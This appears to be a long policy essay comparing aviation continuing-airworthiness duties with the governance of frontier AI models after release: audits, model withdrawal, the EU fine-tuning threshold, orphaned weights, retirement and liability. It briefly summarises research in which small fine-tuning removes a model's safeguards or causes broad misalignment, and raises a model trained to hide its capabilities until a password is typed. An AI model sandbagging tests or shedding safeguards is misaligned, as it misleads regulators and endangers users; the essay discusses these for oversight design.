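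The developer still decides much of what outside assessors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers give outsiders access to private information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. A developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which reflects the best current practice, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

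A tester who can only send prompts to a model cannot tell whether its developer trained it on similar tests, or be sure that the developer will release the same version. Gao and colleagues' method could detect some differences between the versions after release, but it would not reveal the training data. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's unreported simulator test, because it could not evaluate a result it did not know about.

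After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing power, and staff to work alongside its testers. This should improve the tests, but it would also make CAISI more dependent on Anthropic. If CAISI found a serious fault, it might need Anthropic's engineers to explain it and Anthropic's computers to measure it.

Governments can test a model without the developer's permission when its weights are public. In 2025, CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and tested them on its own machines, though it had no access to DeepSeek's training records.

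### Grounding an aircraft and withdrawing a model

| | 737 MAX, March 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | An emergency affecting air safety | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the control of emerging technology |
| Evidence given | Two crashes, with similarities in the wreckage and flight paths | No details in the letter |
| Who had to stop | US airlines, and anyone flying the type in US airspace | Foreign nationals everywhere. In practice, every user |
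| Publication | The FAA published the order and its reasons the same day | A confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
| Way back | Design changes and pilot training, after public consultation | A new filter and private negotiations |
| Duration | 20 months | 18 days |

An airworthiness directive has to state the unsafe condition and the correction, but in June Anthropic had to work out from conversations and other companies' reports what the order required it to correct. The order's speed is not in itself a good objection, since aviation regulators also act before consulting in an emergency, and the FAA's delay in 2019 reflected poorly on the agency.

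Export law is also a poor fit for safety defects. It restricts foreigners' access, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using a jailbroken model. For two weeks it also blocked access for some of the foreign engineers who might have fixed the models, whereas an order grounding an aircraft does not bar the manufacturer's foreign engineers from looking at the drawings.

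Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Under such a law, the government could suspend a model at once but would have to publish its reasons within days, apart from details that would help attackers. CAISI could then report on whether the evidence supported the suspension. This would resemble the FAA's procedure, but would work only if CAISI were free to contradict both the developer and the Commerce Department.

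Other countries played no part in the June decision. When the FAA hesitated over the MAX, China and the EU could ground it because they had authority over the aircraft on their registers and in their airspace. When the United States restricted Fable 5, a hospital in France also lost access to it, regardless of how the French government judged the risk. France could not have kept the model running without a copy of the weights.

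A country can still refuse a model that the United States allows. Italy's privacy regulator did so in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and ChatGPT became unavailable there for about a month. Other governments therefore have part of the freedom that China used when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but they would need their own evidence to use it well. An aviation authority can inspect the aircraft on its register, whereas a government whose citizens use a model on American servers can inspect it only if the developer grants access.

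US export rules generally exempt widely available software, so a letter like the one to Anthropic would probably have no legal force over published weights that people had already downloaded.

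## Modified designs, and designs whose maker has left

An airliner can stay in service for 30 years or more. In that time other companies may modify it, and its designer may sell the design, stop supporting it or go bankrupt. Somebody still has to receive the defect reports and work out the corrections.

### Who is responsible for a modification

When a type certificate holder makes a major change to its own design, the regulator normally amends the type certificate. If another company designs a major change, it applies for a supplemental type certificate. Companies commonly do this for satellite antennas, new cabins and the conversion of old passenger aircraft to carry freight. The applicant must show that it can do the work. EASA sorts major changes into two groups and expects applicants in the more demanding group to be approved design organisations. For simpler changes, a small company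 may instead work to a manual that sets out its design practices, resources and sequence of activities.

The holder of the supplemental certificate is responsible for the change and its effects on the rest of the aircraft. The original holder remains responsible for its own design. It has no general duty to check other companies' modifications, and often could not, because it doesn't have their drawings.

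The modifier may lack data too, since the original load calculations and test results belong to the type certificate holder. EU rules let the modifier rely on its own data if they are adequate. If it relies on the holder's data, the holder must confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to help keep the modified aircraft safe.

Since November 2022, ICAO has also given duties to the *State of Design of Modification*, the country with jurisdiction over whoever designed the change. Suppose a Brazilian company designs an antenna for the Canadian 70-seat airliner, an airline in Kenya installs it, and cracks appear around its mounting. Kenya must have a system for sending a report of the cracks to the Brazilian company. Brazil must have a system for deciding whether to act and for developing the remedy. It must also send any mandatory instructions to Canada and make them available to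 every country. Kenya must watch for instructions from both Brazil and Canada.

Since 26 November 2026 Brazil has also had to send its instructions directly to every country that has a modified aircraft on its register. This may be difficult because a country notifies the State of Design when it first registers a foreign type, but Annex 8 requires no similar notice when an airline installs a modification. Brazil would probably have to rely on the company's sales records.

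### Faults that involve two designs

The cracked skin around the antenna is part of the Canadian design, but the extra load on it comes from the Brazilian one. Under ICAO's system, the defect report therefore goes to both companies, and if Kenya imposes a requirement of its own, it must send it to both Canada and Brazil.

Canada and Brazil might still disagree about the remedy. Under ICAO's rule for engines, if the engine's State of Design and the aircraft's State of Design issue incompatible instructions, those for the aircraft take precedence. Annex 8 has no equivalent rule for modifications, so Kenya would have to choose between their remedies.

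Regulators try to prevent such faults at installation. Supplemental certificates commonly require the installer to determine that the change will not interact dangerously with any earlier modification. The installer is well placed to do this because neither designer knows what else is installed on a particular aircraft.

Two approved designs combined badly on Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11 that caught fire on 2 September 1998 and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. A contractor had installed an in-flight entertainment network under a supplemental type certificate. Canadian investigators found that one of its wires had arced near where the fire probably began, but could not establish that this arc started it. The fire spread through the covering of the aircraft's original insulation blankets, which had passed the flammability test of the time. The entertainment network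 also stayed on when pilots used the switch meant to cut cabin power in an emergency.

The FAA later prohibited the entertainment installation and ordered airlines to replace the insulation. Both orders were necessary because removing only the entertainment network would have left flammable insulation next to hundreds of other wires.

### The EU's one-third rule

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model also changes a design it did not create. The EU's AI Act does not specify when that company becomes the provider of the changed model and takes on a provider's legal duties. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers the company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of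 the computing used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

To take an example, suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

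A bank then fine-tunes the model on 50,000 past conversations with customers, each 2,000 tokens long.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold if the bank cannot know or estimate the original figure | About 1.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The bank's fine-tuning | 100 million | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

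The bank would have to do 50,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model. A company that retrains all the weights would therefore reach the threshold by using a third as much data as the original developer did.

The threshold in the third row is a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. For any model above that level, a third of the actual figure is higher, so a modifier that cannot find out the original model's figure faces a stricter threshold than one that can.

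A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties similar to those of a supplemental certificate holder. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

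It can also be unclear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's API, the customer uploads examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the new weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, so the developer may count as having modified its own model. Any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't create a new model.

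### Small changes with large effects

The main criticism of the one-third rule is that a tiny amount of training can make a model much less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

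The damage can also appear on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A company that tested only the model's programming ability would have missed this.

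Ansari adds Hooker's criticism that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model below the compute thresholds, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

Aviation regulators classify a change by its effect on airworthiness. A small hole for an antenna in a pressurised fuselage may need a supplemental certificate, while repainting the entire aircraft normally does not. The Commission's underlying test also concerns effects, so the Commission could in principle treat a company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute as a provider. But that company would fall below the Commission's only numerical criterion, which is a compute threshold.

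Computing power is a practical criterion for the Commission to use because a company can calculate it easily, whereas measuring a change in risk takes expertise that most modifiers lack. Many companies and hobbyists fine-tune models, usually harmlessly, and if each became a provider, the AI Office would receive more paperwork than it could read. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says that its approach may change. It could keep the threshold and add a short standard test of safeguards, which modifiers would run before and after fine-tuning. A company whose model failed the test after fine-tuning would have to restore the safeguards or accept a provider's duties.

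The original developer has more responsibility for modifications below the threshold. The Commission justifies the one-third figure partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. OpenAI did something like this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, when it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks and measured the resulting capabilities. An aircraft designer has no comparable duty to anticipate every malicious modification, but such modifications are uncommon in aviation.

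One company's change can also affect another's product without any fine-tuning. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital with AI systems from four suppliers. The first system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses it to adjust how readily it alerts nurses on the ward. The first supplier then updates its system, making the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The supplier had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably would not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. But the unchanged ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse, because its thresholds were set for the old estimates.

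In aviation, the installer's check would catch some problems like this. The hospital is in the installer's position because it connected the systems. It can test the combination only if it knows a component has changed, so the first supplier would have to announce the update before releasing it. CERRE does not settle how to divide responsibility among the companies, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

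### How a type certificate holder's duty ends

A holder can pass on its duties by transferring the type certificate. ICAO requires the State of Design to have a procedure that keeps the design compliant during a transfer. The State must also tell every country which organisation is now responsible for the type design, so that defect reports go to that organisation. EU rules allow a transfer only to a company that has shown it can carry out a holder's duties. When Mitsubishi Heavy Industries bought the CRJ regional jets from Bombardier in 2020, it put them under a subsidiary in Quebec, so Canada remained the State of Design.

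A holder can also keep the certificate and pay another company to do the work. EASA accepts this if the holder can show that its agreement with the company ensures that the holder's obligations are properly met.

All duties to deal with defects continue when a type certificate is suspended. The State of Design must tell other countries the cause of the suspension, its expected duration if known, and any action it recommends. It must also keep up its own continuing airworthiness work throughout, because the aircraft still exist and somebody has to find out how to make them safe.

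The problem is more serious when a holder surrenders or abandons its certificate, or ceases to exist, and nobody is left to do the continuing airworthiness work. The State of Design must have a procedure for revoking the certificate in such cases. It tells every country that it intends to revoke it and consults the States of Registry about any extra requirements for the aircraft. Unless there is an immediate danger, it must give the States of Registry ample notice and guidance, because they are about to take over.

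An aircraft type is called an *orphan* if its certificate has been revoked and it no longer has a State of Design. Orphans do not meet the standards of Annex 8. A country can still let one fly on a special certificate, but that certificate isn't valid for international flights, so the owner needs permission from each foreign country. In the EU, an orphan can fly on a restricted certificate if EASA has issued specifications for the type.

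Each State of Registry has ultimate responsibility for the orphaned aircraft on its register. If ten countries each have three aircraft of the same orphaned type, no designer is obliged to combine the countries' defect reports, and three aircraft may be too few for any one country to notice a pattern.

### Concorde

Concorde lost its designer's support while the designer was still in business. Airbus had inherited the aircraft from the French and British companies that built it. In early 2003 it met the only two operators, Air France and British Airways, to discuss future maintenance. According to FlightGlobal, Airbus forecast costs over the next few years that were £40 million higher than the airlines' projections. In April both airlines announced they would stop flying Concorde, Air France at the end of May and British Airways at the end of October.

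British Airways gave commercial reasons for retiring Concorde, citing falling passenger revenue, and said that talks with Airbus had confirmed the need for more maintenance (Breaking Travel News' *Concorde*, 2003). Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, said that Concorde's maintenance needs were increasing fast with age, and promised to support the airlines until the last flight (Breaking Travel News' *Air France Comment on Concorde*).

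Heritage Concorde, an enthusiasts' website, gives Airbus a larger part in the decision, saying that Airbus wanted Concorde grounded for good at the end of October and was unwilling to pass its certificate to another company. The site is weak evidence for what Airbus wanted, but a report from the time supports its account. Business Travel News Europe's *Concorde Continues to Attract Headlines* cites The Times as saying that a plan to keep one aircraft for air shows had failed because Airbus would not back it.

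The two explanations are compatible. A designer does much the same engineering for a small fleet as for a large one. £40 million is more than £3 million for each of the airlines' 12 Concordes, but it would be about £17,000 for each of the 2,300 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in service. The airlines made the final decision, but they based it on a forecast from the company that best understood the aircraft and would have to support it.

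Concorde's retirement was orderly because Airbus supported the aircraft until the last flight and none remained in service afterwards. British Airways' passengers had more than six months' notice, and the surviving aircraft went to museums and other sites where nobody flies them.

### Retiring a model

A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it just as completely. Once the developer switches the model off, no copies remain in use, so there is nothing left to correct. Deployers and users then have to move to another model, so the length of notice matters. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough time to change a model's name in a program, but it may be too little for a hospital that took months to check the old model's summaries.

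Users of consumer products may get less notice. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The model remained available through the API for the time being. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Complaints after the model's brief removal in August 2025 had shown that some users were deeply attached to it.

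A short notice period is easier to defend if the old model is dangerous. Nobody would want an airline to spend six months phasing out an aircraft with a serious uncorrected defect. If the model is merely expensive to run, the developer could agree a longer period with deployers that use it for high-risk work, and charge them for the extra cost.

Some developers keep retired models in storage. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Investigators could therefore run an old model again if somebody later reported harm. But, as with a Concorde in a museum, nobody is monitoring a stored model for faults or preparing corrections. Before returning one to service, Anthropic would have to test it against attacks discovered since its retirement.

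A model's retirement is less complete when other companies have copies. A cloud host or a bank with a licensed model may want to keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. The original agreement could require them to delete the weights on a certain date. Without that requirement, a company that kept using the model would be running something close to an orphaned design, and no government would have agreed to take over the developer's duties.

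### When the developer goes bankrupt

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would lapse if the company ceased to exist, just as an aircraft type can become an orphan when its certificate holder ceases to exist. A company offering chatbot companions might go bankrupt while facing lawsuits over harm to its users, and another company might offer to buy its platform and keep the service running.

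In the United States, the company could sell its assets under section 363 of the bankruptcy code, and a court could let the buyer take them free of many earlier claims. The procedure is designed mainly to raise money for creditors. In the EU, the buyer of a type certificate must first prove that it can carry out a holder's duties, but no AI regulator would have to decide whether the chatbots' new owner could keep them safe.

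Transferring the data is harder. A new type certificate holder needs the old one's defect reports, because an old crack may explain a new one. A chatbot company's equivalent records are its users' conversations, which can be extremely private, and users may well object if the company sells them to another. One compromise would be to give the buyer the company's analyses of past faults, with personal details removed, and have the court preserve any conversations still needed for lawsuits.

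If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its weights might be its most valuable asset, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, whether or not that bidder employed anyone who could correct a fault. Cloud hosts might keep serving the model after the engineers who understood it had left. The developer could pay another company in advance to take over corrections, much as EASA lets a type certificate holder do by agreement. But that company would need the training data and tools as well as the weights, and a solvent developer would be reluctant to give them to a possible competitor.

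Published weights can outlast any of these arrangements. An aircraft wears out, needs spare parts and must have a valid certificate to fly, so the number of orphaned aircraft of a given type tends to fall, and a government can ground those that remain. Weights do not wear out, and anyone who has them can make another copy for the price of the storage. The developer's duty could in theory last as long as the copies do, because the European Commission counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout. But the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Ansari points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform that runs it may survive. A person with a private copy, however, need not use any such platform. If the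 developer closes, the old copies will keep working, but there will be no more corrected versions.

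## Proposals to give frontier developers continuing design duties

No country requires a frontier developer to hold anything like a type certificate, but European law already imposes some of the duties that come with one, and researchers and lawmakers have proposed others.

### Certifying a model

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft types. Developers would need approval from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration before training any model that requires more than 10²⁶ operations, and again before releasing it.

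To get a *training authorisation*, the developer would have to describe the model, its training data and the security of its data centres. It would also have to predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. If the model turned out far more capable than predicted, a board of officials and independent experts could pause the training. The FAA supervises the building of a prototype aircraft less closely. Salvador wants control this early partly because someone could steal or misuse a model before its official release.

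During training, the regulator would draw up a certification basis for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each requirement, then run the experiments on the finished model. The regulator would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, perhaps without revealing in advance which ones. As a warning, Salvador cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. A developer could similarly train a model to seem less capable until someone typed a password.

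A model that passed would get two documents. One, the *model deployment card*, would list the conditions under which the developer could release the model, and any other release would be illegal. If the card allowed use only by the developer's own staff, the developer could not offer the model for sale.

The *instructions for continued safety* would apply as long as the model was in use. The developer and the regulator would periodically retest the model with the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities, because a new tool can make an old model more dangerous. The developer would report harm and near misses to a central database, and tell the regulator before fine-tuning the model to correct a fault. The model would normally stay in service during such a change, but some tests would be repeated if the change was significant. Inspectors would check that the safeguards were still in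 place, and the regulator could fine the developer or revoke its certificate.

The name comes from aviation's instructions for continued airworthiness, which an aircraft designer writes for airlines and mechanics. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator would instead write the instructions for the developer. Hosts would be covered mainly by security rules for the data centres that store or run the model, and deployers would have few duties because the scheme regulates the model, not the products built on it. Salvador gives good reasons for starting with the developer. The developer may use a dangerous model internally before anyone builds a product on it, and the regulators of banks or hospitals would not have enough access to judge the model itself.

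The scheme works best when the developer runs the model. If a cloud company hosted it, the deployment card could require the developer to supply it only to hosts that accepted certain conditions, such as approved levels of precision. For published weights, Salvador suggests that the tests before release should include fine-tuning, since anyone could fine-tune the model afterwards. Those tests would better inform the approval decision, but nobody running a downloaded copy would have to follow the instructions for continued safety.

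### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. Providers must also give companies that build AI systems on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. This information must include the acceptable uses, the software versions the model works with, and the format and maximum size of its inputs. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a signatory normally answers requests for further information within 14 days and keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

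This is better in one respect than the aviation arrangement Brazil complained about, in which airlines get many of the designer's publications only by contract. But the AI Act gives this right to companies that build a model into an AI system, so a host that only sells access to the model, or a dentist who uses a finished product, may not qualify. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

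Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model (including by simulating attacks on it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. A signatory of the code sends the AI Office an updated safety report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

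These are continuing duties, and a developer could hardly meet them without correcting serious faults. But a systemic risk is a large-scale risk, and a fault that gave a few hundred patients the wrong dose of a drug might not count as one. Article 53 contains no duty to correct such a fault, so an injured patient would have to rely on other law.

### Liability for as long as the maker has control

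The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the 1985 rules, a maker could generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence for some defects that arise while the product is still within the maker's control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. The maker can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply one the product needed to stay safe.

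Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and learns in June that it recommends dangerous doses of a common drug. The developer could correct this but does nothing, and in August a patient follows the advice and suffers kidney damage. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about the fault in January. If it had issued a correction in July and a hospital had failed to install it, the developer would normally escape liability for harm that the correction would have prevented. Its position would be similar to that of an aircraft designer that has issued a service bulletin, except that no regulator would decide whether the hospital must install the correction.

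The directive makes a maker pay compensation if the lack of an update harms somebody, but does not itself oblige the maker to supply updates. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss of data not used for work at all. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a software defect or just bad information.

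The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A frontier developer that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify. It could still argue that it lost control of each copy when somebody downloaded it, so here too a developer could reduce its liability by giving up control.

Salvador doubts that liability can be the main safeguard. Victims would find it hard to prove negligence when even developers poorly understand their systems, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed a developer's assets. The directive largely solves the first problem for European victims, but it cannot solve the second. Liability also does not directly protect the next patient, whereas an airworthiness directive gets the defect corrected before anyone else is hurt.

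### Britain's approach to self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer than aviation law to addressing software that keeps changing while other people use it. For each type of self-driving vehicle, an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the legal test of being able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. It must also show that it is reputable, competent and financially sound.

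A separately licensed operator must oversee the journeys of vehicles that have nobody on board ready to take over, for instance by responding when one breaks down in a tunnel. One company may hold both roles, but the duties stay distinct. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame.

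The government has said it expects to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the division works. An authorisation also specifies the places and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Licensing the operator would be easier to transfer to AI. A host could hold a licence to run a model that somebody else remains responsible for, and would lose the licence if it repeatedly ignored corrections.

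### The nuclear alternative

A *design authority* is the organisation responsible for keeping a design safe throughout its service life. In aviation this is the type certificate holder, but in nuclear power it is normally the operator. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, set out this arrangement in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations throughout their Operating Life* (2003), known as INSAG-19.

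INSAG-19 recommends that the operator of a nuclear plant formally appoint a design authority within its own organisation to approve every design change. This group must know how the plant works and why its designers made the choices they did, since an engineer who doesn't know why a pipe is so thick may replace it with a thinner one. The reactor's manufacturer and other original suppliers act as *responsible designers*. They maintain detailed knowledge of their own parts and advise the operator, but the operator keeps overall responsibility.

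There are good reasons for this in nuclear power. A plant may run for 60 years and outlast some of the companies that designed it. Its operator modifies it repeatedly, so two plants that began alike become different. The operator also holds the safety licence, and international conventions direct most claims for nuclear damage to the operator alone.

If AI followed this arrangement, a bank that ran its own copy of a model would be the design authority for that copy and would pay the developer for advice. This would work even if the developer could not see how the bank used the model, and the bank would remain responsible if the developer closed. The arrangement would also suit published weights better than aviation's system does, because it places the duty on whoever has the copy.

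Companies that run AI models would struggle to take on design duties themselves. Few could explain why a model behaves as it does, and they would need training data and tools that developers rarely share. Even nuclear operators, which have many engineers of their own, still need the manufacturer's help. Nuclear operators also have to learn about faults in one another's plants, and after the Chernobyl accident they set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators partly for this purpose. That association serves a few hundred reactors, whereas a popular set of model weights may have many thousands of users.

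Transferring design duties to the operator might suit a defence ministry that had fine-tuned a licensed model and ran it on a closed network. The ministry could employ specialists, and no outsider could monitor the model. The developer would formally transfer its design records, as happens when a type certificate passes to a new holder, and then support the ministry under contract. A hospital could not take on these duties unless it joined with many other hospitals.

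### Proposals in the United States

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator that brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The article warns that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements. FINRA inspects brokerage firms repeatedly, so a faithful copy would have to keep examining developers after they released their models.

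Three other proposals cover what happens after release in more detail. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October. It calls for federal safety standards and an independent audit before release, with separate standards for open-source models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text yet.

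The FRONTIER Act is a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes duties that would increase with a developer's revenue and spending on AI. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

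| | Cantwell's framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing checks | Continuous testing by government and outside experts | A yearly audit for large developers, and ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier for very large ones | Periodic evaluations by evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
| Reports of danger | Developers report safety incidents, including unsafe self-improvement by a model | Developers report critical safety incidents. Verifiers refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | Evaluators report an imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of finishing an assessment |
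| Stopping a model | Enforcement still undecided | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days at a time on a full one | The government can block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |

Like airworthiness directives, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would have to state their basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did not do this. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. But the orders would restrict what a frontier developer does with its model, so a host with its own copy could apparently keep running it.

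The licensed verifier would have a similar role to the Boeing employees who judged compliance for the FAA, but would work for a separate organisation. It could see the developer's unredacted records at any time, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether such verifiers were independent of the industry. The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much vaguer than EASA's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

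Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has agreed to rewrite part of the bill.

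The draft grew out of a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Developers would publish a *system card*, a description of a model and its tests, for each new model or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months. Like the bills, the draft would mainly require developers to test and report. A type certificate holder's central duty is to keep supplying corrections, but none of these proposals, as published so far, clearly requires a developer to do so for as long as other companies run its model.

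### Is misuse the designer's problem?

Many of the worst harms people fear from AI would come from criminals and terrorists using a model that works as designed. An aircraft designer is not normally at fault when somebody crashes an aircraft on purpose, so requiring AI developers to correct defects may seem to miss the main danger.

Aviation regulators have changed design requirements in response to deliberate attacks. After hijackers took over four airliners in September 2001, the FAA set new standards for cockpit doors, and airlines had to install stronger ones by April 2003. A door that an attacker could easily break down was now a design problem. A certificate for an AI model could similarly specify how well its safeguards must resist attack. A jailbreak that defeated them would then count as a defect, whoever used it.

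Cockpit doors also show why such corrections need testing. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A filter against cyberattacks can also block legitimate use, though with milder consequences. For example, Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Some misuse would remain outside any design duty. If a swindler asks a model for a friendly letter to a pensioner, the model has no fault for its developer to correct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would go much further and protect certified developers from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when customers misuse their models. That could leave a victim with nobody to sue except a criminal who has no money. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, following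 federal rules gives a developer no immunity from liability under state law.

A middle position would make the protection depend on meeting the continuing duty. A developer could be protected from claims over misuse it had no reasonable way to prevent, but lose that protection if it knew about a jailbreak and missed the deadline for fixing it. This would give engineers a strong reason to close known gaps quickly, but it might also discourage them from looking for new ones, so the developer would need a separate duty to search.

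### Requirements that nobody can test yet

FAA requirements can be precise. At one stage of take-off, a twin-engined airliner must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. An engineer can test both, but nobody can yet write a complete list of such testable requirements for a frontier model.

Salvador considers gaps in the list of safety requirements perhaps the most serious problem for *Certified Safe*. Regulators may not think of every danger, or may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen. Dangers may also combine in ways that a list of separate requirements does not cover. It is also hard to prove that a model meets each requirement, because tests of AI models are often unreliable.

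Even good tests would cause trouble in large numbers. Suppose a certification basis had 200 requirements, and each test wrongly failed a satisfactory model 1% of the time. If the errors were independent, a model that met every requirement would have a chance of

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of passing everything at the first attempt. The developer could repeat the failed tests, but with enough attempts an unsafe model might pass by luck.

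Salvador suggests starting with broad principles and making them more specific as regulators gain experience. If a requirement is too abstract to test directly, the developer would break it into smaller claims and present evidence for each. The regulator could examine that evidence but would still have to judge whether the claims together show that the model is safe.

This objection applies much more strongly to approval before release than to duties afterwards. A developer can collect defect reports, find the causes, tell the companies that host its models and supply corrections without a complete list of requirements. Aviation regulation doesn't depend on a complete list either, since EASA can find an unsafe condition in a design that meets every rule. Lawmakers could therefore start with the duties after release. ICAO worked in the opposite order, setting design standards 25 years before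 it had rules on passing on airworthiness information, but engineers could already calculate whether a wing would hold.

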